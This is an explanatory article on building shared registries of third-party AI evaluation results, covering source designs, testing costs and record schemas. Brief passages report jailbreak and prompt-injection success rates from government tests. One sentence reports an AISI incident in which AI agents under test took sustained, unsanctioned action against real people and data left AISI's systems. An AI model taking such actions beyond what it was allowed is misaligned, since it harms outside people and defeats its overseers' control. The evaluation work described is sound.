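# Shared registries of third-party AI evaluation results: how to build one, when results can be compared, and what has been learned so far

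## Why independent results about the same AI model are hard to bring together

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Developers publish first-party results from tests of their own models. Third-party results come from people independent of the developer, such as university researchers, government institutes and companies that sell testing. A registry is a shared, searchable collection of third-party results from many sources, with rules for what can be included. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of researchers, runs two early projects that come close to this. Every Eval Ever is a crowdsourced database of results, and Evaluation Cards is a website that displays those results and marks what is missing from them.

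Suppose a hospital wants to let its doctors consult a language model about difficult cases. It is choosing among the current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the person responsible for the purchase wants to know what independent testers have found about them. Several groups have probably tested each model, but their results are spread across journal papers, leaderboards, developers' reports, government test reports and the logs of testing software, and the reader faces a different obstacle in each.

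### Following the search

A hospital will probably start with the medical journals, where the first difficulty is the number of studies. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025, roughly 3.2 a day. Only 1,048 of them used data from real patients, while the others relied on simulated cases or exam-style questions. At least a quarter of all studies had sample sizes below 30. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models tested and Google's Gemini and Bard 13.1%, leaving about a fifth for all other developers, including Anthropic.

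The study nearest to the hospital's question is probably NOHARM, by a team from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions. NOHARM is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed scoring rule. Its items derive from questions that family doctors sent to specialists, and a model scores well when its recommendations match the judgement of a panel of physicians. The Dutch outlet ICT&health, in *De 12 meest nauwkeurige AI-modellen voor medische vragen*, reported scores of 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.3% for GPT-5 and 58.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers have since replaced all three models. The scores are also hard to match to an edition of the study, because the article covers 31 tools, whereas *First, do NOHARM* (2025) evaluated 45 language models and four clinical systems that look up sources.

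This kind of delay is normal. *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes an Oxford University study in which people sought health advice from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

Results reported under the same model name may come from different versions of the model. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticised a meta-analysis of mental health studies for pooling results under "GPT-4", a name that covered several successive versions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Zhang argued that the pooled figure did not describe any system a clinician could use. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who conducted the meta-analysis, agreed in *Authors’ Reply* that one label may cover versions that behave differently,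 but said they had recorded versions and test dates where the original studies gave them.

The version is one part of the setup, which is everything about a run that can change its score, including prompts, sampling settings, software and limits. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* tested five chatbots through their public web pages in April 2026, with internet access on, default settings and a Simplified Chinese interface. It reports all of these details, which many clinical teams don't do. A hospital that plans to connect a model to its own records system still cannot tell how much of the result would carry over. Only one of the hospital's three developers, OpenAI, appears in the study, with gpt-4o-mini.

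Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score, are easier to keep current, but Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Every Eval Ever* that the large ones export little structured information about how the scores were obtained. Some rank models on a blend of several benchmarks, so a reader with a medical question cannot tell which part of the blend matters. When two sources disagree about a model, sometimes by as much as 20 percentage points according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, readers cannot find out why from the table. The problem is not limited to leaderboards. Of the 134,652 results on the EvalEval Coalition's site, 78% lack at least one setup detail needed to rerun the test, most often the limit on output length.

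The hospital will at least find its three current models in the developers' reports, but developers choose what goes into them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, published coding results but none on hacking ability, resistance to attack or safeguards. Developers also leave out more of the setup than third parties do. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and third parties. The third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a rerun, and the developers had filled in none. Some outside testing also passes through the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside organisations gave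 Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, for Anthropic to reproduce and compare with its own.

Independent testers sometimes rate a model lower than its developer does. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written and judged free of contamination. Contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, can make its score overstate its ability.

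Government reports like CAISI's are the most careful documents in the search but perhaps the least useful to the hospital. CAISI's report is a 21-page PDF, and a reader must copy its scores out of a table by hand. Its capability benchmarks cover hacking, software, science and mathematics, but not patient care. To measure maximal capability, CAISI ran them on versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the system-level safeguards switched off, while the versions sold to the public have them on. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suspects the cause is differences in the system prompt, the token budget and the scaffold, the tools, prompts and control code that let a model work through a task step by step as an agent.

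A regulator worried about hacking would find two government institutes in agreement about GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the model similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks, and CAISI reached the same conclusion. Each institute used its own mix of tasks, so only their overall judgements can be compared, not their scores. Some other government results are for models that buyers can't get. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models never released to the public, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, which relays an official announcement.

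The remaining option is to use the logs from a harness, the software that sends items to a model, collects the responses and scores them. A log can hold item-level data, which is the model's response and score on each item, as well as the overall score. The hospital's staff could use such a log to see how a model handled each case, but they would need to know the files exist and have someone who can work with them. Batzner and colleagues found 31 different reporting formats when they gathered results from harnesses, leaderboards and papers.

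### Five kinds of finding

Had the hospital got past all of these obstacles, its findings would still differ in kind.

Benchmark scores are the most familiar kind of result, usually given as the share of items a model got right. Their meaning depends heavily on the scoring rule, and one study can produce several figures that a hospital could quote as its result. *Μελέτη έδειξε ότι τα chatbots της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης αποτυγχάνουν* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, gave 21 chatbots 29 standard clinical cases. The chatbots scored between 81% and 90% on conventional accuracy, but between 64% and 78% on an index the researchers designed to cover the whole course of a case. Given only a patient's age, sex and symptoms, they failed more than 80% of the time to produce a suitable list of possible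 diagnoses.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a model to do something it should refuse or ignore. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that in 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts under jailbreaking (prompting designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for US models. The rate depends on the attacks used as well as on the model. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks that plant instructions in an agent's emails, calendar or documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. But when CAISI's automated system searched for new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds than the closed US models did. Reporting only the 0% success rate for the known attacks would leave out this difference.

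*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes human uplift studies as testing whether an AI system meaningfully improves a user's ability to carry out a task, compared with the status quo, such as an internet search. The result is a difference between groups of people, so it depends on who took part and how they used the system. The Oxford researchers attributed most of the bad health advice in their study to how users had asked their questions, which no test without users could have found. This kind of evidence probably matters most for the hospital, but it is scarce. Chen and colleagues found 19 prospective randomised trials among their 4,609 studies.

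In graded agent runs, a model works through a long task with tools and earns credit for how far it gets. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's report, has 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 16 possible marks of progress, from triggering the flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. A score of 21.4% could come from a little progress on many flaws or complete success on a few. AISI grades differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty and, separately, simulated networks for multi-step attacks.

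A database built only for scores would leave out findings that matter to buyers but have no number. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. ECRI, an independent safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top technology hazard in health care for 2026.

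### What a registry is for

A registry stores these results as records. A record is a structured entry that holds the results of a run and the facts needed to interpret them, and a schema specifies which fields a record has and what each may contain. For example, one record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives the model Grok-2 a score of 0.038 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. To make that score interpretable, other fields identify the tester (Arcadia Impact, a third party), the harness (Inspect AI, version 0.3.87), and the scale (a proportion between 0 and 1, with higher values better).

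The hospital can use a registry to look up three models and see who has tested them, on what and when. It can also check the results, because a reader who knows the setup can rerun the test or judge whether it resembles the intended use. One thing to check is elicitation, the effort an evaluator made to get a model's best performance. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a record that omits the prompt leaves out part of the reason for the score.

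Results are hard to compare because two results are comparable only when a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models rather than to the setup or chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives an example of chance: a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Comparing results from different tests requires linking, which uses models or items that the tests share to place the scores on one scale. CAISI does this when it combines several benchmarks to estimate that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities are similar to GPT-5.2's.

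A registry also shows what nobody has tested. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems, and most pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one reporter. Prospective registration, in which evaluators publicly declare a study and what it will measure before it starts, would also reveal studies that were planned but never published. If a group had registered a trial of one of the hospital's three models and then published nothing, the hospital could at least ask why.

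The last purpose is to save money. IBM Research put the cost of reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever at up to $370,000. That estimate excludes agent runs, reasoning models and repeated runs, which are much more expensive.

Readers want different things from evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations in technical, engineering and policy roles. Nearly all the technical evaluators cared whether someone else could rerun a test. Every policy participant brought up who had reported a result, and they wanted clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical detail. Both groups worried about comparing results. The hospital's purchaser and government buyers are closer to the policy readers. CAISI, which is part of NIST, the US standards institute, is working with the federal purchasing agency to support evaluation when the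 government buys AI. Researchers who study evaluation want item-level data in bulk. Developers also have an interest, at least in correcting wrong numbers about their own models.

A registry can hold a complete and accurate record of a test that measures the wrong thing, and many medical tests may have this problem. ICT&health reports that many newer models score above 90% on medical licensing exams, but that the best system it covers scored 62.3% on NOHARM. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to judge one model's answers to questions from two medical benchmarks. The panel flagged 13.4% of the answers as critically harmful on MedQA and 2.9% on PubMedQA. The study did not measure how accurate the answers were, so it cannot settle how accuracy and harm relate, but it suggests that a safety finding from one medical benchmark may not hold on another.

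Other tests have become too easy. On OTIS AIME 2025, a set of 30 advanced high school mathematics problems, the five models in CAISI's table scored between 97.1% and 100%, so even perfect documentation of those runs would not help anyone choose among the models. Pooled item-level data can make such weaknesses visible sooner. Batzner and colleagues used it to estimate the difficulty of individual items in three datasets. They concluded that GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, may soon be too easy to separate models, while a benchmark built on the word game Wordle will probably stay hard for longer.

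## Choosing a design: gathering published results, running the tests centrally, or storing results with the models

The builders of a registry must first decide where its results will come from. They can collect results that others have published and convert them into one format. They can run every model themselves under one setup. Or, if they already host models for download, they can let anyone attach results to a model's page and build leaderboards from those results. This choice largely determines how far readers can trust a comparison between two models, which models the registry can cover and how much money it needs.

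### Gathering what others have published

A registry that gathers published results starts from sources such as leaderboard data files, harness logs and papers. For each kind of source, someone writes a converter, a program that copies the scores, model names and settings into the matching fields of the schema. A second program checks that the required fields are present and hold the right type of value. The record then enters the database with a note of where it came from. Every Eval Ever works this way, and so does OpenEval, a collection of item-level data.

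Gathering published results is an inexpensive way to cover many models and benchmarks. Every Eval Ever launched in February 2026, and by early May Batzner and colleagues counted 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in it. None of the central testers described below covers nearly as many.

The drawback of gathering published results is that details missing from the sources will also be missing from the registry. About 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever came from alphaXiv, a website built around research preprints, and over 98% of all run records don't identify the platform through which the tester accessed the model. Scores can vary widely between platforms. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, in which Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through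 others. If a registry has one score for such a model and no provider recorded, its maintainers can fill the gap only by asking the original tester or running the test again. When two sources disagree, Every Eval Ever keeps both results.

### Running every test under one setup

A central tester chooses the benchmarks and runs every model on them with the same prompts, sampling settings, scaffold and scoring rule. This makes the scores much easier to compare. The tester publishes them, sometimes with the logs.

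*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) among the frameworks that standardised the benchmarking of language models. HELM also released item-level records, so other people can check its work. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for the open Pythia models contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the same HELM recipe picked different items the second time because the order of the rows had changed somewhere in the data-processing software. Faults like these can occur even when a central tester documents its setup carefully, and probably nobody would have noticed them without the released records.

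Hugging Face, a company whose website (the Hub) stores open models and datasets, took the same approach with its Open LLM Leaderboard, which began ranking open models in 2023. The leaderboard's second version used six tests, covering instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge. Every Eval Ever holds 27,444 results from Hugging Face, six for each of 4,574 entries. Published results are rarely this complete, and a registry that only gathers them cannot fill the gaps unless somebody else runs the missing tests. Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard, and its *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes it in the past tense, but the scores remain available in Every Eval Ever.

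Epoch AI launched its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced an overhaul, after which the group stored the prompt, response and score for every question. It runs its tests in Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, with an empty system prompt and each model's default temperature (the setting that controls how much its answers vary). It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Anyone can read the logs for most tests after solving a CAPTCHA, which is meant to stop bots from copying the questions into training data.

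The Hub both runs tests centrally and gathers results from elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 59 benchmarks from the Hub feed Epoch's composite index, which covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of those benchmarks itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and uses developers' own scores for the other 14. Epoch says it relies on outside results partly because some valuable tests would be too expensive to run.

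Epoch's results also show that a uniform setup can be unfair to some models. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model often answered in the wrong format, for which Epoch gives no credit. Anthropic reported 65% on the same benchmark for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured 55%. Epoch suspects that the settings differed, but says it could not find the exact cause because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

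The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has a wider commercial scope. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0 of the firm's composite index, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Five of the nine are private. The firm also runs tests outside the index, including tests for images, speech and languages other than English. Within the index, it repeats small tests more often than large ones, with five runs for a set of 40 hard science problems and one for a set of 3,000 knowledge questions.

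Private items are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Epoch's experience with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it keeps mostly private, suggests that this is a serious drawback. The first version turned out to have an error rate of 43% on its three easier tiers and 40% on the hardest. Epoch now has a second version, and for models with scores only on the first, it rescales those scores to allow for the errors.

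Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) applies central testing to agents. Its harness accepts any agent with a simple programming interface, runs it on separate virtual machines and records every call to the model. Kapoor and colleagues used it to run 21,730 rollouts (an agent's attempts at a single task) across nine models and nine benchmarks. They found that only two of the nine benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

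The results in Princeton University's *HAL* depend on the scaffolds that the team picked. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the best result with the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, is 51.1%, for Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with a scaffold that uses Anthropic's Claude Code, far better than it did with CORE-Agent. When the team corrected grading errors by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved. A reader who had seen only the Opus 4.5 result with CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated the model. The team also had to throw out one customer service scaffold because log analysis, done after they had paid for the runs, showed that its example material contained actual benchmark tasks.

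HAL's site now lists 26,597 rollouts, on the same number of benchmarks as before. But the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring agents' reliability, and the site's top results include no model newer than Opus 4.5. Foundations and Princeton pay for the project, and OpenAI and Google have given credits for testing their models.

NIST (2026), the newest central tester, launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July to test models on data that developers cannot see. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment and publishes each named model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. A hospital could in principle supply its own cases and get careful measurements of several models in return, although at first NIST will choose data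 providers partly by how easy their tests are to add.

AITE is still very small. Its three tests cover spotting quantum dots (tiny electronic devices) in measurement images, checking whether software has identified genetic variants correctly, and recognising public safety events in video frames. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entry for each, called "Example Model 1". NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but has given no dates for the later phases. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on other data. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor score can stay away.

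### What it costs to run the tests again

Central testers have to pay for every run. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of repeating everything in Every Eval Ever, about 230,000 model-benchmark pairs. They assumed that each benchmark has 1,000 items and that each item needs 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, and developers charge by the token.) Each run therefore uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The estimate adds 60% because testers often use a second model to grade the answers, so the totals rise to 160,000 and 32,000.

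At a mid-range price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.48 and the output costs $0.48, so a run costs $0.96. The whole collection then costs:

230,000 × $0.96 ≈ $221,000

With a very cheap model and no grading model, a run costs $0.018 and the total is about $4,000. With an expensive model priced at $5 and $25 per million tokens, a run costs $1.60 and the total is just under $370,000.

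The weakest assumption is probably that each answer takes 20 tokens of output. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If each answer took 2,000 tokens, the same calculation would give about $48 per run and $11 million in total. Batzner and colleagues consider their figures a vast underestimate.

Agent tests cost far more than ordinary questions. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 rollouts, or $1.84 each. That is nearly 2,000 times the cost of one question in the mid-range estimate above, where 1,000 items cost $0.96. Most of the difference comes from the amount of text. The HAL logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per rollout, compared with 192 per item in the estimate. An agent works in many steps, and at each one the scaffold typically sends the model much of what has happened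 so far, including web pages, files and error messages.

The cost also varies a lot between tests. Evaluating one agent cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The scaffold and model also affect the cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored two percentage points lower. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on this test because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

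These prices are from September 2025, and prices change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. But each figure is for a single pass, and repeating a test to measure chance variation multiplies the cost. A central tester must also pay staff. Before the HAL harness, setting up one agent benchmark could take someone a week, and running it one task at a time could take several more weeks.

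### Storing results with the models

Hugging Face chose a different design when it launched Community Evals in February 2026. The company no longer runs the tests for a leaderboard of its own. Instead, the Hub collects scores from the pages of the models it hosts. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* sets out the steps:

1. The owner of a benchmark dataset adds a file that describes the task and how to run it, in a format based on Inspect's. The Hub checks the file, and the owner asks Hugging Face to put the benchmark on its list of approved ones.
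2. Someone who has tested a model writes a short results file. It must name the dataset and the task and give the score. The date, the dataset version, notes on the setup and a link to the source are all optional.
3. The model's owner can add this file to the model's repository, the folder that holds its files and their history. Anyone else opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or close.
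4. The Hub shows the score on the model's page and adds it to the benchmark's leaderboard. An outsider's score appears while the pull request is still open.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* lists the first three benchmarks as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It also notes that the Hub keeps the history of every results file, which is a strength of this design because readers can see who added or changed a score and when. Other people can also build on the leaderboards, because programs can read the data directly.

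The minimal results file is a weakness because a tester can submit a valid one without describing the prompts, limits or scaffold. Hugging Face's examples give one score as 20.90, apparently a percentage, and another as 0.412, apparently a proportion, but no field in the file states the scale. The benchmark's file describes a procedure, but a score copied from a paper may come from a different one.

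Badges next to each score are meant to help readers judge it. A score gets the "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect and the results file carries a valid cryptographic token. The badge is useful evidence that a real run produced the score. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) describes it as proof that others can reproduce the result. That seems too strong, because a second run can differ by chance. The badge also does not show whether the model saw the test items in training, whether the prompt suited the model, or whether the person who started the run was independent of the developer.

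The other three badges certify less. "Community" means that someone submitted the score through a pull request that is still open, so an outsider's score loses the badge once the owner accepts it, even though the same person ran the test. "Source" means that the score links to logs or another site, and "leaderboard" links to the benchmark's dataset. None of the four badges shows whether a result is first-party or third-party.

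"Verified" can also mean that the submitter's identity has been confirmed. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that the coalition's website puts a checkmark on results that an organisation submits through its official Hugging Face account. A developer can earn the checkmark for tests of its own models, and an independent tester can earn it without using Hugging Face's computing service.

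The main problem with hosting is a lack of independence. Model owners can close pull requests and hide results on their own pages, so a page may show only good scores because the model is good or because its owner kept bad ones off. Hosting also works only for models that have a page. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies gathered results to the Hub, and the tool has to leave out models without a page there. Closed commercial models often have none, so the hospital from the previous section would probably not find its three candidates.

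### Weighing the designs

| | Gatherer | Central tester | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of setup | None; can only record what the source reported | High, except for changes made by the companies that serve the models | Low; the benchmark's file describes a procedure, but submitters can report other runs |
| Coverage | Very wide but uneven | Narrow, with fewer gaps | Models with a page and approved benchmarks |
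| Cost | Staff time for converters and corrections | Every run, from about a dollar to over $1,000, plus staff | Low for the platform; submitters usually pay for the runs |
| Independence | Mixed, depending on who ran each test | Usually good, though some testers accept credits from developers | Weak, because owners can submit and hide scores |
| Typical failure | Missing details that nobody can recover | One mistake in the setup affects many models, or updates stop | Owners hide bad scores, or readers trust a badge too much |

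Central testers do not fully control which version of a model they test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an API address without notice. Some services that resell access to many models may also serve versions compressed to different degrees under the same name. A tester who repeats a test six months later may therefore get a different score without having changed anything.

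For a new registry with a modest budget, gathering published results seems the best place to start. It is the only one of the three designs that can quickly show who has tested what, and its cost does not rise with the price of running agents. But gathered results are a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores, because the records often omit the test setup. Some central testing would help with those choices, and the cost estimates suggest starting with ordinary question sets. At $0.96 a run, 1,000 reruns would cost less than one agent evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web.

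Storing results with the models looks more useful as a way to reach readers than as the foundation of a registry. The EvalEval Coalition already uses it this way. Before adding scores to a model's page on the Hub, its tool checks for existing scores there and in open pull requests, flags any conflicts, and waits for a person to approve the changes. Each new score links back to the full record in Every Eval Ever. The tool supported four benchmarks at first, so this approach still has narrow coverage.

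A registry that combines designs should let readers filter results by design. Epoch does this by keeping its own runs and outside results in separate tables. It also tells readers that it knows less about how the outside results were produced.

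## What each record has to contain

Every registry needs a rule for what each record must contain. A record needs enough detail for a reader to interpret the score, but each required detail excludes results whose testers never wrote it down. The schema behind Every Eval Ever is a good example of this trade-off because its maintainers have had to fit 31 reporting formats into it, and they have published both the reasons for their choices and their users' complaints.

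Batzner and colleagues developed the schema in the open, following the example of Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback and about 110 gave informal comments. The team included a field if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and the team expected others to be able to report it in future. The maintainers dropped the remaining candidates or moved them to free-form `additional_details` fields.

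### Reading one record

The example record below follows version 0.2.2 of the schema. Its identifier and time stamp are fictional, but the result is real. LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when Hugging Face ran the test with HELM's code.

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/meta_llama-65b/1760492095",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1760492095",
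  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "helm", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": { "id": "meta/llama-65b", "developer": "meta" },
  "evaluation_results": [ {
    "evaluation_name": "MMLU",
    "source_data": { "source_type": "hf_dataset", "hf_repo": "cais/mmlu" },
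    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.637 }
  } ]
}
```

The opening lines identify the record. `schema_version` lets software apply the right rules to old records after the schema changes. `evaluation_id` combines the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time. The file also gets a random name, so that a second run of the same test doesn't overwrite the first. *Review summary*, which lists 79 unresolved comments on this version of the schema as of July 2026, refers to a case where files for two versions of a test called ARC ended up with the same name.

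The required `retrieved_timestamp` field (15 October 2025 here) records only when someone copied the result into the registry. The test date is optional and missing from this record, so a score from 2023 could appear to be from 2025. The test date matters more than the retrieval date when a company updates a model without changing its name. Commenters on the schema noted that copied results often lack a test date.

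The source block keeps readers from mistaking a developer's own score for an independent one, or a copied figure for one the contributor measured. `documentation` means the contributor took the score from a paper, post or leaderboard, while `evaluation_run` would mean it came from a run. `third_party` is right here because Hugging Face did not make LLaMA. The other options are `first_party` and `self`, which covers contributors who ran the test themselves. `self` is awkward because those contributors could work for the developer or be independent. Commenters also found the field confusing when a website republishes other people's scores. One suggested recording the names of the evaluator, the benchmark's creator, the model's developer and the contributor, and working out the relationships from those. That would also show when a tester wrote the benchmark, but it only works if everyone spells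 the names the same way.

The `eval_library` field names the harness. LLaMA 65B also scored 48.8% on MMLU with a different harness, the LM Evaluation Harness. A record of that result would look almost the same as the one above, apart from the harness and the score. Without the `eval_library` field, a reader would see a 14.9-point gap with no explanation.

The model block holds the model's identifier, with a date where the developer supplies one (as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`), so that nobody merges two versions. It can also hold the platform that served the model or, for a model run locally, the software that ran it. This information would have helped explain the HELM records full of empty answers. HELM's recipe instructed the software to stop each answer at the first line break. In the official run, every answer from one Pythia model began with a line break, so the software left it empty. The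 rerun, on different serving software, did not have this problem. The official records did not include the platform that had served the model, so Batzner and colleagues had to work it out from HELM's old code and files.

The optional `generation_config` block records settings such as the temperature, maximum output length and stop sequences. The illustration leaves it out, as most real records do. Readers can use these settings to judge how much variation to expect. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the HELM records and the reruns agreed on about 92% of item scores. Some disagreement was normal because the recipe set the temperature to 1, so the models chose their words partly at random.

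In the results block, `source_data` identifies the dataset, and `metric_config` gives the direction and range of the score. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The range shows whether a score is a percentage or a proportion, which readers could confuse in Hugging Face's own examples.

The name of the metric needs care too. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If L is the model's total prediction error (the summed cross-entropy), then:

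token perplexity = e^(L ÷ number of tokens)

word perplexity = e^(L ÷ number of words)

Llama-2-7B has a token perplexity of 5.47 and a word perplexity of 8.79 on the same text with the same L. For OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Models divide text into tokens differently, so no single factor converts one measure into the other. If a registry stored both as "perplexity", a reader might compare Llama's 8.79 with OPT's 10.86 and badly underestimate the gap between the models.

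The schema still allows some errors in this block. The field that identifies the metric drew nine comments, more than any other field. One user complained that averages over a suite of tests, such as the "Mean win rate" in older HELM data, have the same structure as results on single benchmarks. The user's software has to guess which is which, and a wrong guess would count the same results twice.

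The last block, the item-level file, is optional. Each line holds one item's prompt, reference answer, response and score, plus a hash (a short code computed from the item's text). In the HELM comparison where the rerun had picked different items, all 1,000 item numbers matched but none of the hashes did. Comparing by item number would have paired unrelated questions and still produced a plausible figure.

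### What official guidance adds

Evaluators now have several official lists of what to report. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, built on it in July with advice for third-party evaluators, and still linked to the initial draft. ISED lists five elements: the intent of the test, its methodology, the specifications of the model, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and selective disclosure, which means withholding details that would be dangerous to publish. It also wants evaluators to declare conflicts of interest.

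The table compares the main requests from the network and ISED with the Every Eval Ever schema.

| What evaluators should report | Place in the schema |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and the use it should inform | No field of its own |
| Exact model version | Required, as part of the identifier |
| Provider that served the model | Optional |
| Version of the test code | Harness version required, but "unknown" is accepted |
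| Prompts and sampling settings | Optional |
| Whether safeguards were on | No field of its own |
| Judge model and its instructions | Optional |
| Uncertainty | Optional |
| Limitations of the test | No field of its own |
| Ties between tester and developer | Broad category in the source block |
| Full logs | Optional, as an item-level file |

Contributors can put information that has no field into `additional_details`, but software can't search free text reliably. Safeguards probably deserve their own field. A buyer who didn't know that CAISI had switched them off for some tests could expect the commercial version to do things it refuses to do.

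A test's purpose also affects how far its result applies to other situations. ISED points out that an evaluator may test what happens when someone asks a question once, or when they ask it in hundreds of different ways to get round a refusal. The two tests could use the same questions and produce very different but correct rates of harmful answers.

Neither list of fields captures elicitation well. The network advises evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report the score from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 2–5 items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Tuning a prompt on the items used for the final score tends to overstate the model's ability. But an evaluator who follows the advice on a 1,000-item benchmark will report a score from 200–300 items, which a reader could easily take for a score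 on the whole benchmark. A record therefore needs to show which items the score covers and whether the evaluator tuned anything on them.

The guidance is less useful for deciding what to make compulsory. The network acknowledges that third-party evaluators may lack the resources to do everything on its list, but does not say which items they should prioritize.

### How much to require

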